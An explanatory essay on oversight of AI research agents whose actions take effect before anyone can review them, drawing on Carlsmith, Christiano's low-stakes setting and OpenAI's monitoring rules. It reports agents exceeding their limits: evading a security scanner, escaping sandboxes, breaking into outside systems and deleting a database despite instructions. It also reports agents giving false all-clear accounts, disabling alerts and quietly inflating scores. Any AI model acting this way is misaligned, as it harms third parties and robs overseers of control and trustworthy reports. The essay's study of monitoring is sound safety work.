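# AI research work in which doing the work and producing the result are the same act

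## How AI research work is normally checked

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and running AI systems. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but in 2026 the leading companies hand a growing part to AI agents, which write code, start and monitor experiments, and report the results. This work is usually checked the way scientists and engineers have long checked each other's, by reading the result before anyone relies on it. That method suits a proof or a draft paper, but it works badly when the research itself changes something in the world. If an agent runs an experiment or reconfigures a cluster of computers, the change has already happened by the time a reviewer has a result to read.

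### What a research agent does

In this field, an agent is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to pursue a task over many steps. The model issues a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model issues the next command.

Suppose a researcher asks such an agent whether a new mixture of training data makes a small model better at arithmetic. The agent starts in the team's repository, which stores the project's code and the history of every change. It copies the code, edits the copy, and tries the edited program in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach. It then submits a job to the job queue, the waiting list for time on a shared cluster's processors. When the job's turn comes, it starts a training run, which adjusts the model's weights, the millions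 or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights that engineers can return to if something goes wrong. The agent compares the new model with the old one, writes up the results and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the team's code, which colleagues can read, comment on and reject.

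Many training runs use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore acts while it learns.

The agent's *conduct* is what it does while working: the commands it runs, the messages it sends, the processors it occupies and the systems it changes. Its *output* is what it produces, in this example a measurement, a trained model, a write-up and a proposed code change.

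### How much of the research agents now do

Outsiders learn about the extent of such work mostly from the companies that do it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. By that measure Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where the AI collaborates under close human direction. Nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

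The 26% figure should be read with some care because Claude models graded Claude's share of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, grouped them under 542 headings, some broader than others, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had separate Claude models assign the levels. The definition of "leads" includes a supervising human, so the figure does not count work done without human attention.

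OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, makes a comparable claim, that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly reads that ratio as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

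Outside checks are scarce. The most substantial comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings as showing that AI caused most of the acceleration, while human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. This fits the companies' account, but it concerns the pace of progress and so cannot confirm the 26%. Readers also cannot retrace the assessment, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)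 discloses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained in its report *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of the subject depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary company releases, and this is still largely true.

### Two grounds for trusting the work

A developer can rely on an agent's work for two quite different reasons.

One safeguard is corrigibility, the agent's disposition to accept correction, limits and shutdown from the people responsible for it. A corrigible agent stops a job when its supervisor tells it to, uses only the processors it has been allotted, leaves the monitoring software alone and does not try to get around a refusal. Corrigibility governs the agent's conduct but does not guarantee the quality of its work. An obedient agent can still botch a statistical test, and corrigibility only helps if somebody notices the mistake and corrects the agent.

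The other is verification, which means establishing by inspection or test that an output is correct and safe to use. In its purest form, it depends only on the output, so a sound proof passes even if the agent that produced it disobeyed instructions.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers how far people can verify research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, which is hard to check. Carlsmith starts by asking how a person could find out whether the output of any process has a desired property. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or look into the professors' reputations and the peer review, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most judgments mix the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi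 partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing a story that good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code check may catch every honest mistake and still miss a bug that an employee hid on purpose.

Process-focused evaluation is closely related to corrigibility and easily confused with it. Evaluators study an AI's process for evidence about its output. They want to know whether an AI that does well on problems people can check will also do well on problems they cannot, or whether its internal workings show an intention to deceive. Corrigibility is a trait of the AI itself that lets people stop or redirect it, whatever they think of its results.

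The baseline for output-focused evaluation is for people to read the work as they would read a colleague's. Carlsmith points out that this is harder with an AI. A reviewer usually has good reason to think that a colleague was trying to do honest work, but may lack that evidence about an AI. The AI may flatter the reviewer's biases, cheat the test directly, or produce something the reviewer has no idea how to judge. AI systems can help with the reading, for example by breaking the evaluation into smaller pieces or by arguing opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith doubts that they can be extended indefinitely. A large team of average crowd workers would seem poorly placed to assess new work in string theory, however many debates they heard.

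Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to judge aims to improve a single clear number, such as a model's error in predicting text. The questions in ordinary empirical science and mathematics are fuzzier, but these fields have a good record of settling them, because experiments constrain the hypotheses and formal methods constrain the arguments. Conceptual work, such as philosophy, lacks both constraints and has a much weaker record. A good deal of alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that part.

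In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even agents that are not trying to sabotage anything would leave systematic, undetected errors in tasks without clear criteria. They reason that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They do not measure an error rate, but they identify a real weakness in any checking process that relies on reading alone.

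Carlsmith's optimism relies on experiments, whose feedback makes empirical results comparatively easy to verify. But running an experiment means acting on machines, and inspection of the outputs tends to come after those actions have taken effect.

### A worked case: an AI-written proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers, and credited Claude with the crucial steps. He released the argument as files in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he published no version for human readers because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out,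 and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude does badly if judged by its process, because the human author cannot fully vouch for the argument. This turned out not to matter much, because Lean can confirm that the argument establishes the claim at the top of the file. Lean cannot confirm that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to compare the formal statement with the original and look for unfinished steps or hidden assumptions. An independent project began checking the files on the day of the announcement, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. By November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported independent formal verification, with a full human explanation still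 outstanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years.

Nobody came to harm from the waiting, however long it took. Three features of the case explain why.

1. The output does nothing until someone uses it. The files sat on a website. The many theorems that mathematicians have proved on the assumption that the hypothesis is true stayed conditional, exactly as before.
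2. A review stands between production and use. Mathematicians do not build on a claimed proof of this size before others have checked it, and the prize rules make the same caution formal.
3. A rejected output can be discarded at no cost. Had the check failed, readers would have deleted their copies. The computing time that went into the proof was gone either way, so rejecting it would have cost nothing further.

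Where all three conditions hold, review is enough to protect the people who use the result, because the result can reach them only through review. The protection is only as good as the reviewers, and this is where the worry of Bowkis and colleagues applies. But the reviewers can take their time, because the proof doesn't change while they reread it or bring in someone cleverer.

An AI-written draft paper meets the same conditions, but the check is weaker because the text alone doesn't show a referee whether the agent ran the experiment it describes, or ran it properly. The referee can rerun the code, and AI systems have become good at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The draft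 can stay in its folder until it has been checked, but the agent has to run the experiments before it can write about them.

Software teams have deliberately built the three conditions into their routine. A pull request keeps an agent's edits apart from the main code until a colleague accepts them, and rejecting them leaves the main code unchanged. Waiting for review slows the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, though that figure includes waiting for instructions as well as approvals. A company in a hurry therefore has a constant reason to reduce review, even for work that could have waited.

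### Research that does not wait for review

For its September post, OpenAI sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, with a notable rise in monitoring runs. A design, unmerged code or an analysis can wait until somebody reads it before it is used. The "run" phase covers training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving finished models to users, and little of that work can wait for review in this way.

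Four activities break one or more of the conditions that protected the readers of the proof. *Running experiments* uses processor time, and may send requests to outside systems, before there is any measurement to review, and rejecting the measurement undoes neither. *Launching training runs* delays other people's jobs in the queue and, under reinforcement learning, sets a model acting well before anyone can inspect the model that results. *Executing code* takes effect immediately, so a reviewer can't stop a command to delete a directory once it has run. *Modifying shared infrastructure* (the computers, storage, repositories and job queues that other people's work also depends on) puts the change into use as it is made. Colleagues' jobs run under the new setting at once, and restoring the old setting does not rerun them. The disruption can spread widely. On July 20, 2026, after discovering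 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service its training depended on, and reinforcement learning fell sharply while its research teams reorganised their work around the new restrictions.

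## When an act of research is also its result

When an agent runs experiments, launches training runs, executes code or modifies shared infrastructure, at least part of what it delivers is a change in the world that it makes by doing the work. Research work of this sort is an *inseparable activity*.

Economic statisticians made a similar distinction long ago. A draft of the IMF's balance-of-payments manual describes a service as production that changes the condition of whoever consumes it, and notes that services generally do not exist apart from their production. A haircut cannot be stored and inspected later, but software can, so the manual treats software as something people may trade separately, like goods. An AI research agent supplies both goods and services, often within the same minute.

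### Three forms of inseparable activity

An inseparable activity is defined by the timing of its *point of effect*, the moment when an output begins to change something outside the record of the work. In such an activity, that moment comes while the agent is still working. A proof, by contrast, takes effect when somebody relies on it, perhaps years after the agent has finished. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter engineering version of this idea in *Cordon*, a system that holds back agents' actions until it has checked them. An effect "commits" when it becomes durable or visible to outsiders and the software can no longer automatically roll it back. A change to a local file commits when it moves from a working copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when it is sent.

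Suppose the temporary storage on a research cluster is 97% full, jobs are crashing for lack of space, and an administrator asks an agent to free 50 terabytes. The agent writes a short script to delete files there that nobody has modified in more than 90 days. The task is routine, and GNU's *Deleting Files*, part of the manual for the standard search tool `find`, uses almost the same one as its worked example. Until the agent runs the script, it meets the three conditions that made review sufficient for the proof. Once the agent runs it, the output is free space, produced by destroying files, and the point of effect is the first deletion.

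An activity can be inseparable in three ways:

- *The changed state is itself the deliverable.* The administrator wanted space, and the script was only a means to it. An edited cluster configuration is the same kind of deliverable, since what the team asked for is a cluster that behaves differently.
- *The act changes things besides the record it yields.* An agent that tries out a new version of a chatbot on a live service brings back a table of figures, and the table can wait for review. By then some customers have already received the worse answers.
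- *The information exists only if somebody performs the act.* In their study of coding agents on Harvard's research cluster, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, point out that a program's speed depends on behaviour that may be hard to infer from its code. To learn which processor suits the program, the agent has to run a sample of the work. A reviewer who refuses the run also goes without the number.

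A single piece of work can have all three features. The mildest cases are close to ordinary desk work. For example, a measurement on an isolated machine uses some processor time and changes little else. How much protection an inseparable activity needs depends on what else it changes and who relies on those things.

### The four activities taken apart

Each activity has a part a reviewer can read in advance, the execution, a record of what happened, and a state that remains afterwards.

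| Activity | What a reviewer can inspect beforehand | Execution | Record | State left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an experiment | Protocol, code, list of systems to contact | Requests go out and users may meet the altered service | Measurements and logs | Spent processor time, and whatever users and outside systems received |
| Launching a training run | Training code, data, settings, requested processors | The job takes its place in the queue, then adjusts the weights | Error curves and test scores | A new model, saved checkpoints, other people's delayed jobs |
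| Executing code | The command, the program and its inputs | The machine carries out the instructions with the user's permissions | Text on the terminal | New, altered or missing files, and messages already sent |
| Modifying shared infrastructure | The proposed change beside the current setting | The new setting comes into force | An entry in the change log | A system on which everybody's jobs now run differently |
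| Freeing disk space (invented example) | The script, and a list of the files it would delete today | Files disappear one after another | The names of the deleted files and the space gained | Free space, and no old files |

The record of an experiment usually covers much less than what was run. Zheng and colleagues logged the Harvard cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. People who used coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, usually to revise something and resubmit, while people cancelled 2.3%. The median agent took 16.3 minutes between submissions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the contrast may come from the kind of researcher who uses agents. Write-ups seldom mention the abandoned attempts, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a later reviewer may be unable to tell which of many runs produced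 the reported result.

Training runs leave time for inspection. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that designed and trained models on a shared cluster, describes a typical cycle. The agent edited the code or settings in less than a minute and submitted the job in seconds, and training then took minutes to days. The wait in the queue was often the longest part. Anyone can read the settings during that wait without delaying the work.

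Executing code leaves the widest gap between what a reviewer can read and what happens. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. A request to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The agent's own account afterwards can also omit the damage. Where a report showed how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. One announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People post such reports because something went badly, so the figure doesn't indicate how agents usually behave.

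Changes to shared infrastructure are often short and easy to read, but a reviewer sees only the altered line and not the hundreds of jobs that depend on it. *ASCEND* (2026) describes an agent system for shared research computers in which the agent prepares jobs, watches for failures and then "proposes or performs" limited repairs. A colleague can turn down a proposed repair before it takes effect, but once the agent has performed one, it has already changed the environment in which the next job runs.

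Public descriptions of agent systems more often explain how agents act and how their actions are recorded than when someone can intervene. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and similar documents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents used tools and 37 how the system traced the agents' actions, but only 6 made clear when a person or a rule could intervene. Some developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

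### What the class leaves out

Plenty of things that go wrong in AI research are not inseparable activities, and some of them need a different remedy.

*Accidental side effects* are changes that the agent could have avoided while still delivering the same output. Zheng and colleagues explain that an agent searching a large directory tree on a shared cluster can overload the server that keeps track of the files, which slows down every other user. The slowdown is accidental because a narrower search would have found the same file. A live experiment's effects on its users are not accidental in this sense, because the experiment can't be run without them. The invented cleanup is a less obvious case. If the script deletes a dataset that a colleague needs, the loss looks like a side effect, but deleting files was the job, and the agent did it badly. More careful habits would remove most side effects,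 but they would not make a deletion something that people can review at leisure.

*Dangerous outputs that have no effect until someone or something uses them* fall outside the class, however bad they are. A script that would wipe the entire cluster is far more dangerous than a harmless comment added to a live configuration file, but whoever receives the script can still decline to run it, while the comment is already in place when a reviewer sees it. The user may be a machine, however. If the agent saves its script in a folder whose contents the cluster runs every night, the script will run without any further human decision, so the agent has in effect acted by saving the file.

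When an agent uses bad methods but produces a harmless result, only its conduct is at fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that was assigned a problem to solve. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers, and worked around a security scanner that got in its way. A solution obtained like this could still pass every check. When doing the work and producing the result are the same act, the reverse can also happen, and an agent that follows every instruction and hides nothing may still deliver a harmful change.

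This is also why inseparable activities blur the line between governing an AI's behaviour and checking what it produces. Carlsmith contrasts judging an output with judging the process behind it, assuming that an evaluator has two things to look at. Someone who watches the cleanup script run sees the process and the output taking shape at the same time.

### "Everything is a proposal first"

There is a serious case for saying that none of this calls for special treatment:

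1. Somebody can write a proposal before every act.
2. A proposal is an ordinary output, which reviewers can check before anything happens.
3. So checking outputs is always enough.

Several recent designs for agent software use this reasoning. *Parallax* (2026) is subtitled "Why AI Agents That Think Must Never Act". *Never the Number* (2026) proposes that a component that can make things up may influence which action is proposed but never which is executed, because a wrong figure can be corrected later but an executed action has already happened. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) turns the principle into a rule that a program can check against the log: the agent must propose every destructive step and get the user's confirmation before taking it, and must read any state before changing it. In the paper's main test, the base model deleted or sent something 94 times without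 confirmation.

#### Can somebody always write the proposal?

A single command can be checked before it takes effect, because separate software carries out whatever the model writes. Shi and DiFranzo explain that a checkpoint between the two can stop a risky proposal. *SPECMEM* (2026) gives an idea of the delay this causes. It concerns software that saves time by running a guessed command before the model has confirmed it, so a wrong guess leaves its effect behind. In a simulation, the software did not run any tool early if the tool's makers had declared it unsafe, a rule that guaranteed there would be no wrong irreversible actions. The delay was modest. In each stream of 400 calls, about 214 safe guesses still ran early, and about 41 correct but unsafe ones had to wait.

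A research project takes many commands, though. According to Zheng and colleagues, an agent's plan emerges as the agent acts, looks at the result and plans again. Writing out the whole plan in advance would require knowing the results. The alternative is for the agent to propose each command as it comes, but agents at Harvard issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, which would give a reviewer about 17 seconds for each.

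Even with unlimited time, judging each small proposal separately would not amount to judging the whole. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a system failure by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarising them, and preparing a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they can leak the key. In 45 multi-step tasks with risks of this kind, an unprotected agent let a forbidden effect through every time, and checks modelled on existing defences caught 14 in time. Their own system caught all 45 by holding the effects back and judging them together, though that result comes from their own tests and may not carry over to other tasks. The weakness of step-by-step checks is the more useful finding, and it matches OpenAI's experience that steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

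The agent with the full disk has the same difficulty. It cannot write a sensible script until it knows what is taking up the space, and finding out means searching the whole storage system, which may slow the cluster for everyone. It also cannot say beforehand what it will do if the first round of deletions frees too little.

#### Is the proposal an ordinary output?

A script and a proof are both texts, but the reader of a proof checks the thing people will use, while the reader of a script tries to predict what will happen when a machine runs it. That depends on the environment as well as the text. For example, one common command on the Harvard cluster deletes a folder whose name the script has stored in a variable. In 3.5% of its uses the variable was empty, so the same line of code pointed to the top of the file system.

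Changing a script while it is running can destroy data, as happened at Kyoto University in December 2021, with no AI involved. The university's supercomputer used a backup script that also deleted log files older than ten days. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), improved the script and renamed a variable to make it easier to read. According to HPE's apology, which The Stack reported, engineers then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer began reading the new version partway through, when some variables had no values, and deleted researchers' files instead of logs. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) put the loss at about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, from 14 research groups, 4 of which could not restore their data from backup. Someone who read only the new script could easily have missed the problem, since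 on HPE's account it came from swapping the versions mid-run.

The environment can also change after a sound review. GNU's *Race Conditions with -exec* describes the risk created by the gap between `find` selecting a file and another program deleting it. That gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, but waiting for approval can extend it to days. Suppose the administrator in the invented example reads the script on Friday, checks the list of files it would delete, and approves it to run on Monday. On Saturday, a colleague moves last year's reference dataset into the temporary storage. The files keep their original dates, so on Monday the unchanged script finds a dataset that nobody has modified for a year and deletes it.

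#### Does the agent do what it proposed?

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the act will match the approved plan. This is mostly a safe assumption for ordinary programs, but an agent that keeps making choices as it works is less predictable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, includes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of agents ignoring an instruction and 28 in which the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long session to fit the model's limits. Making models better at following instructions would not solve the second problem, because the model no longer has the instruction.

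A departure from the plan can become permanent, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. During a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest rules asked entrants to open a pull request on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and opened a pull request. OpenAI soon closed it, but other contestants had already used the method in their own entries.

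Sometimes the agent leaves a doubt out of the proposal and mentions it only afterwards. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could apply to more than one record. In one version, where the action was an irreversible cancellation, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only in its final message, after the cancellation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) assumes that the work will drift. Its procedure has the agent look for unresolved choices before it carries out a plan, and review its adjustments and results before it reports.

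On the invented cluster, Monday's deletions free only 30 terabytes because other people's agents have been refreshing the dates on old files to protect them from cleanup, a trick that Zheng and colleagues observed at Harvard. The agent still has a target of 50, so it lowers the age limit from 90 days to 60 and runs the script again without the administrator's agreement.

### How much of the objection survives

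Quite a lot survives if the software around the agent does more than collect approvals. Developers can stop an agent from departing from its plan by having other software carry the plan out. *Never the Number* requires each confirmed request to correspond to exactly one effect, which ordinary software then carries out. In the invented example, the administrator would approve a fixed list of files, and a simple program would delete only those files. The Saturday dataset and everything between 60 and 90 days old would have survived. The case study of the model-designing agent describes the same remedy. The agent's written instructions forbade training on the machines that people use to log in, but it did so once anyway, and afterwards a small program rejected any such attempt.

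The uncertainty about the environment can be addressed in a different way, by running the work on a copy first and reviewing what it did. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3 they mistook the damage for part of the job, but it was still only in the copy, where the user could reject it. This supports the objection better than written proposals can, because the reviewer no longer has to predict the effect from the text.

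Checking an action in a copy only works for changes that fit inside the copy. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent cannot unread a secret. *Parallax* (2026) concedes that emails, published messages and calls to outside services may be irreversible, and relies on human approval for them. Holding back a message delays its effect but gives the reviewer no information about what the recipients will do. A copy of a live service also lacks the live customers. A trial measurement is itself a measurement, so the agent has already acted by the time there is a figure to review. Checking beforehand is therefore not always enough. Checking a proposal is enough when the proposal is short and fixed, the environment doesn't change, and the software that executes it has no discretion. Checking a copy is also enough for many local changes.

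Even local changes can be hard to try out before committing to them. The administrator could have had the agent move the old files to a holding folder and waited a month for complaints, which would probably have revealed the reference dataset. But a holding folder on the same disks frees no space. Without other storage, the administrator gets the 50 terabytes only when the files are deleted.

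## Checking after the effect

The administrator with the full disk could approve a list of files in advance, but would learn only after the deletion whether anybody missed them. A lot of research work is like this, and people often let it go ahead and check it afterwards. That is sometimes adequate, depending on how much harm an act can do before somebody responds and whether the reviewer can tell that it was harmful.

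### Review latency

The *review latency* is the interval between the point of effect and the moment a reviewer is able to respond. It can be measured in minutes or in the number of further actions the agent takes in the meantime. It includes the time a person or monitoring program takes to notice the act, work out whether it is a problem and decide to intervene, and the time the intervention takes to take hold.

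The faster harm builds up, the more a given latency matters. Suppose the cleanup script is deleting 50 terabytes of data at one terabyte a minute, and a monitor raises an alarm after half an hour. An administrator who stops the script immediately saves the remaining 20 terabytes, but one who first spends half an hour checking whether the alarm is genuine saves nothing. An hour's delay does less harm when a model is training on the wrong data, since it wastes an hour of processor time and the team can discard the model. Even a second's delay matters when a password leaks, because a stranger can copy it in that time.

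Reviewers can also misjudge when an action took effect. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet reached a public chatbot, and the company then found other similar cases. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered that its review process had misread some of the alerts. When an agent had failed to get the information it was seeking, the process counted the attempt to reach outside as failed, although requests had already gone out. The attempt took effect when the request was sent, because its contents were then on somebody else's computer, whether or not a useful answer came back.

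The check can also come weeks after the effect. Mediafax reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal and opened some private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI identified the incident 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on September 10.

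### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described conditions under which correcting an AI after the fact would be good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care mainly about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He does not claim that the world is like this. He proposed the setting as a manageable part of the alignment problem, one that leaves out the difficulty of making an AI behave well in situations nobody had anticipated.

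The formal version has three quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions the AI makes, one after another.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) bounds the harm of one decision. It is the largest difference that any single choice can make to the expected value of what follows, supposing that the AI behaves as intended from then on.
- *k* is the delay before developers can retrain the system on a decision, counted in further decisions. What happened at decision number *t* can influence decision *t + k*, but none before it.

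The target is a total loss of some constant times ρk√T, compared with an AI that behaved as intended throughout.

The argument for this target starts from how ρ measures harm. If we replace a perfectly behaved AI's decisions with the real AI's, one at a time from the beginning, each replacement adds at most ρ to the loss, and these additions sum to the total loss. The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that keep adjusting as they run. For convex problems, a mathematically convenient class, the standard training method of adjusting the weights slightly after each example is known to have a total excess loss that grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. The system keeps making mistakes, but they become rarer or smaller. Christiano works through the case in which k is 1 and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

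A guarantee like this is useful only if it improves on the bound we would have without it. Since no decision can do more than ρ of harm, T decisions can never do more than ρT. The new bound is lower than this trivial one only when T exceeds k². Suppose one decision can do at most $10 of harm and 1,000 decisions pass before retraining catches up. Ignoring constants, the two bounds compare as follows.

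| Decisions (T) | Trivial bound (ρT) | Low-stakes bound (ρk√T) | Low-stakes bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 |
| 10 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 cents |

The result adds nothing for the first million decisions, but at a hundred million it cuts the bound tenfold. Christiano also looks at the product ρk, the total damage the system can do before retraining, and regards the bound as meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. In this example ρk is $10,000, a small sum for a large company. If a single decision could do $10 million of harm, the same delay would put $10 billion at risk.

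#### Why nobody has to foresee every bad act

In the low-stakes setting, an overseer only has to judge decisions that the AI has actually made. An overseer who had to approve the AI once and for all would need to think of every situation in which it might go wrong. When circumstances change, the AI may do badly for a while. Its developers then retrain it on the new cases, and by assumption the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. So the overseer only needs to recognise a bad decision afterwards, which is usually much easier than predicting it.

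This describes much research work quite well. Nobody at Harvard needed to foresee every pointless job an agent might submit to the cluster. A bad job wastes some processor time, and a limit on job size caps the waste. Somebody can look through the week's jobs on Friday and change the agent's instructions or training accordingly. Deleting files is a worse fit, because ρ has to cover the most valuable file the agent could delete, and the administrator may not know which file that is.

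The argument depends on the square-root guarantee, which is unproven for neural networks because they do not belong to the convex class. Christiano thinks something similar is likely to hold in practice, but would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. He also concedes that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, since some consequences take years to appear. The realistic aim is therefore to do as well as a well-behaved AI would, judged by the best estimate available at the time.

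The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful for fast agents. If every command counts as a decision, an agent working around the clock at the Harvard median of 3.53 commands a minute would make about 5,000 decisions a day. Even if its developers retrained it daily, k would be about 5,000, and the bound would improve on the trivial one only after some 25 million decisions, or 14 years. Ten agents running the same model would need nearly 140 years, because ten times as many decisions would pass before each retraining. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real losses would probably start falling much sooner. But a developer who wants to rely on late review should put most of their effort into keeping ρ small.

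The assumption is that, in the world the AI works in, no AI can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, since either would prevent the correction that everything else depends on. An agent can weaken that protection without intending to do either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts. Switching off an alert may do no direct harm, but it delays review of whatever would have triggered it.

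#### Small harms that nobody understands

Christiano himself warns that low stakes do not make an AI safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what AI was doing, it could still cause enormous trouble there by making things worse one small step at a time.

The mathematics does not rule this out, because retraining can only reduce harm that somebody recognises. An agent might maintain the software that a research team uses to score its models. Over a year it might make a thousand small edits, each of which inflates the scores very slightly but seems reasonable to the colleague who checks it. If the team then retrains the agent on the colleague's verdicts, which were all favourable, the agent learns to keep making such edits. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors that survive review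 applies here too, and a small ρ does not reduce it. Reviewing after the effect works only if the reviewer is able to notice the harm and the harm can wait to be corrected.

### OpenAI's monitoring rules

Most public figures on review latency in AI research come from OpenAI, which tightened its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

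OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the new arrangements. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word-sized unit of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

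This places the burden of proof sensibly, because doubt leads to a pause. But the first 30 minutes start when the system surfaces the activity, not when the act occurs. A detector that takes an hour to flag something therefore delays review by an hour without causing the target to be missed.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring this closely takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, though the share varies a good deal between tasks. In August the company required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a more powerful model then in preparation, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

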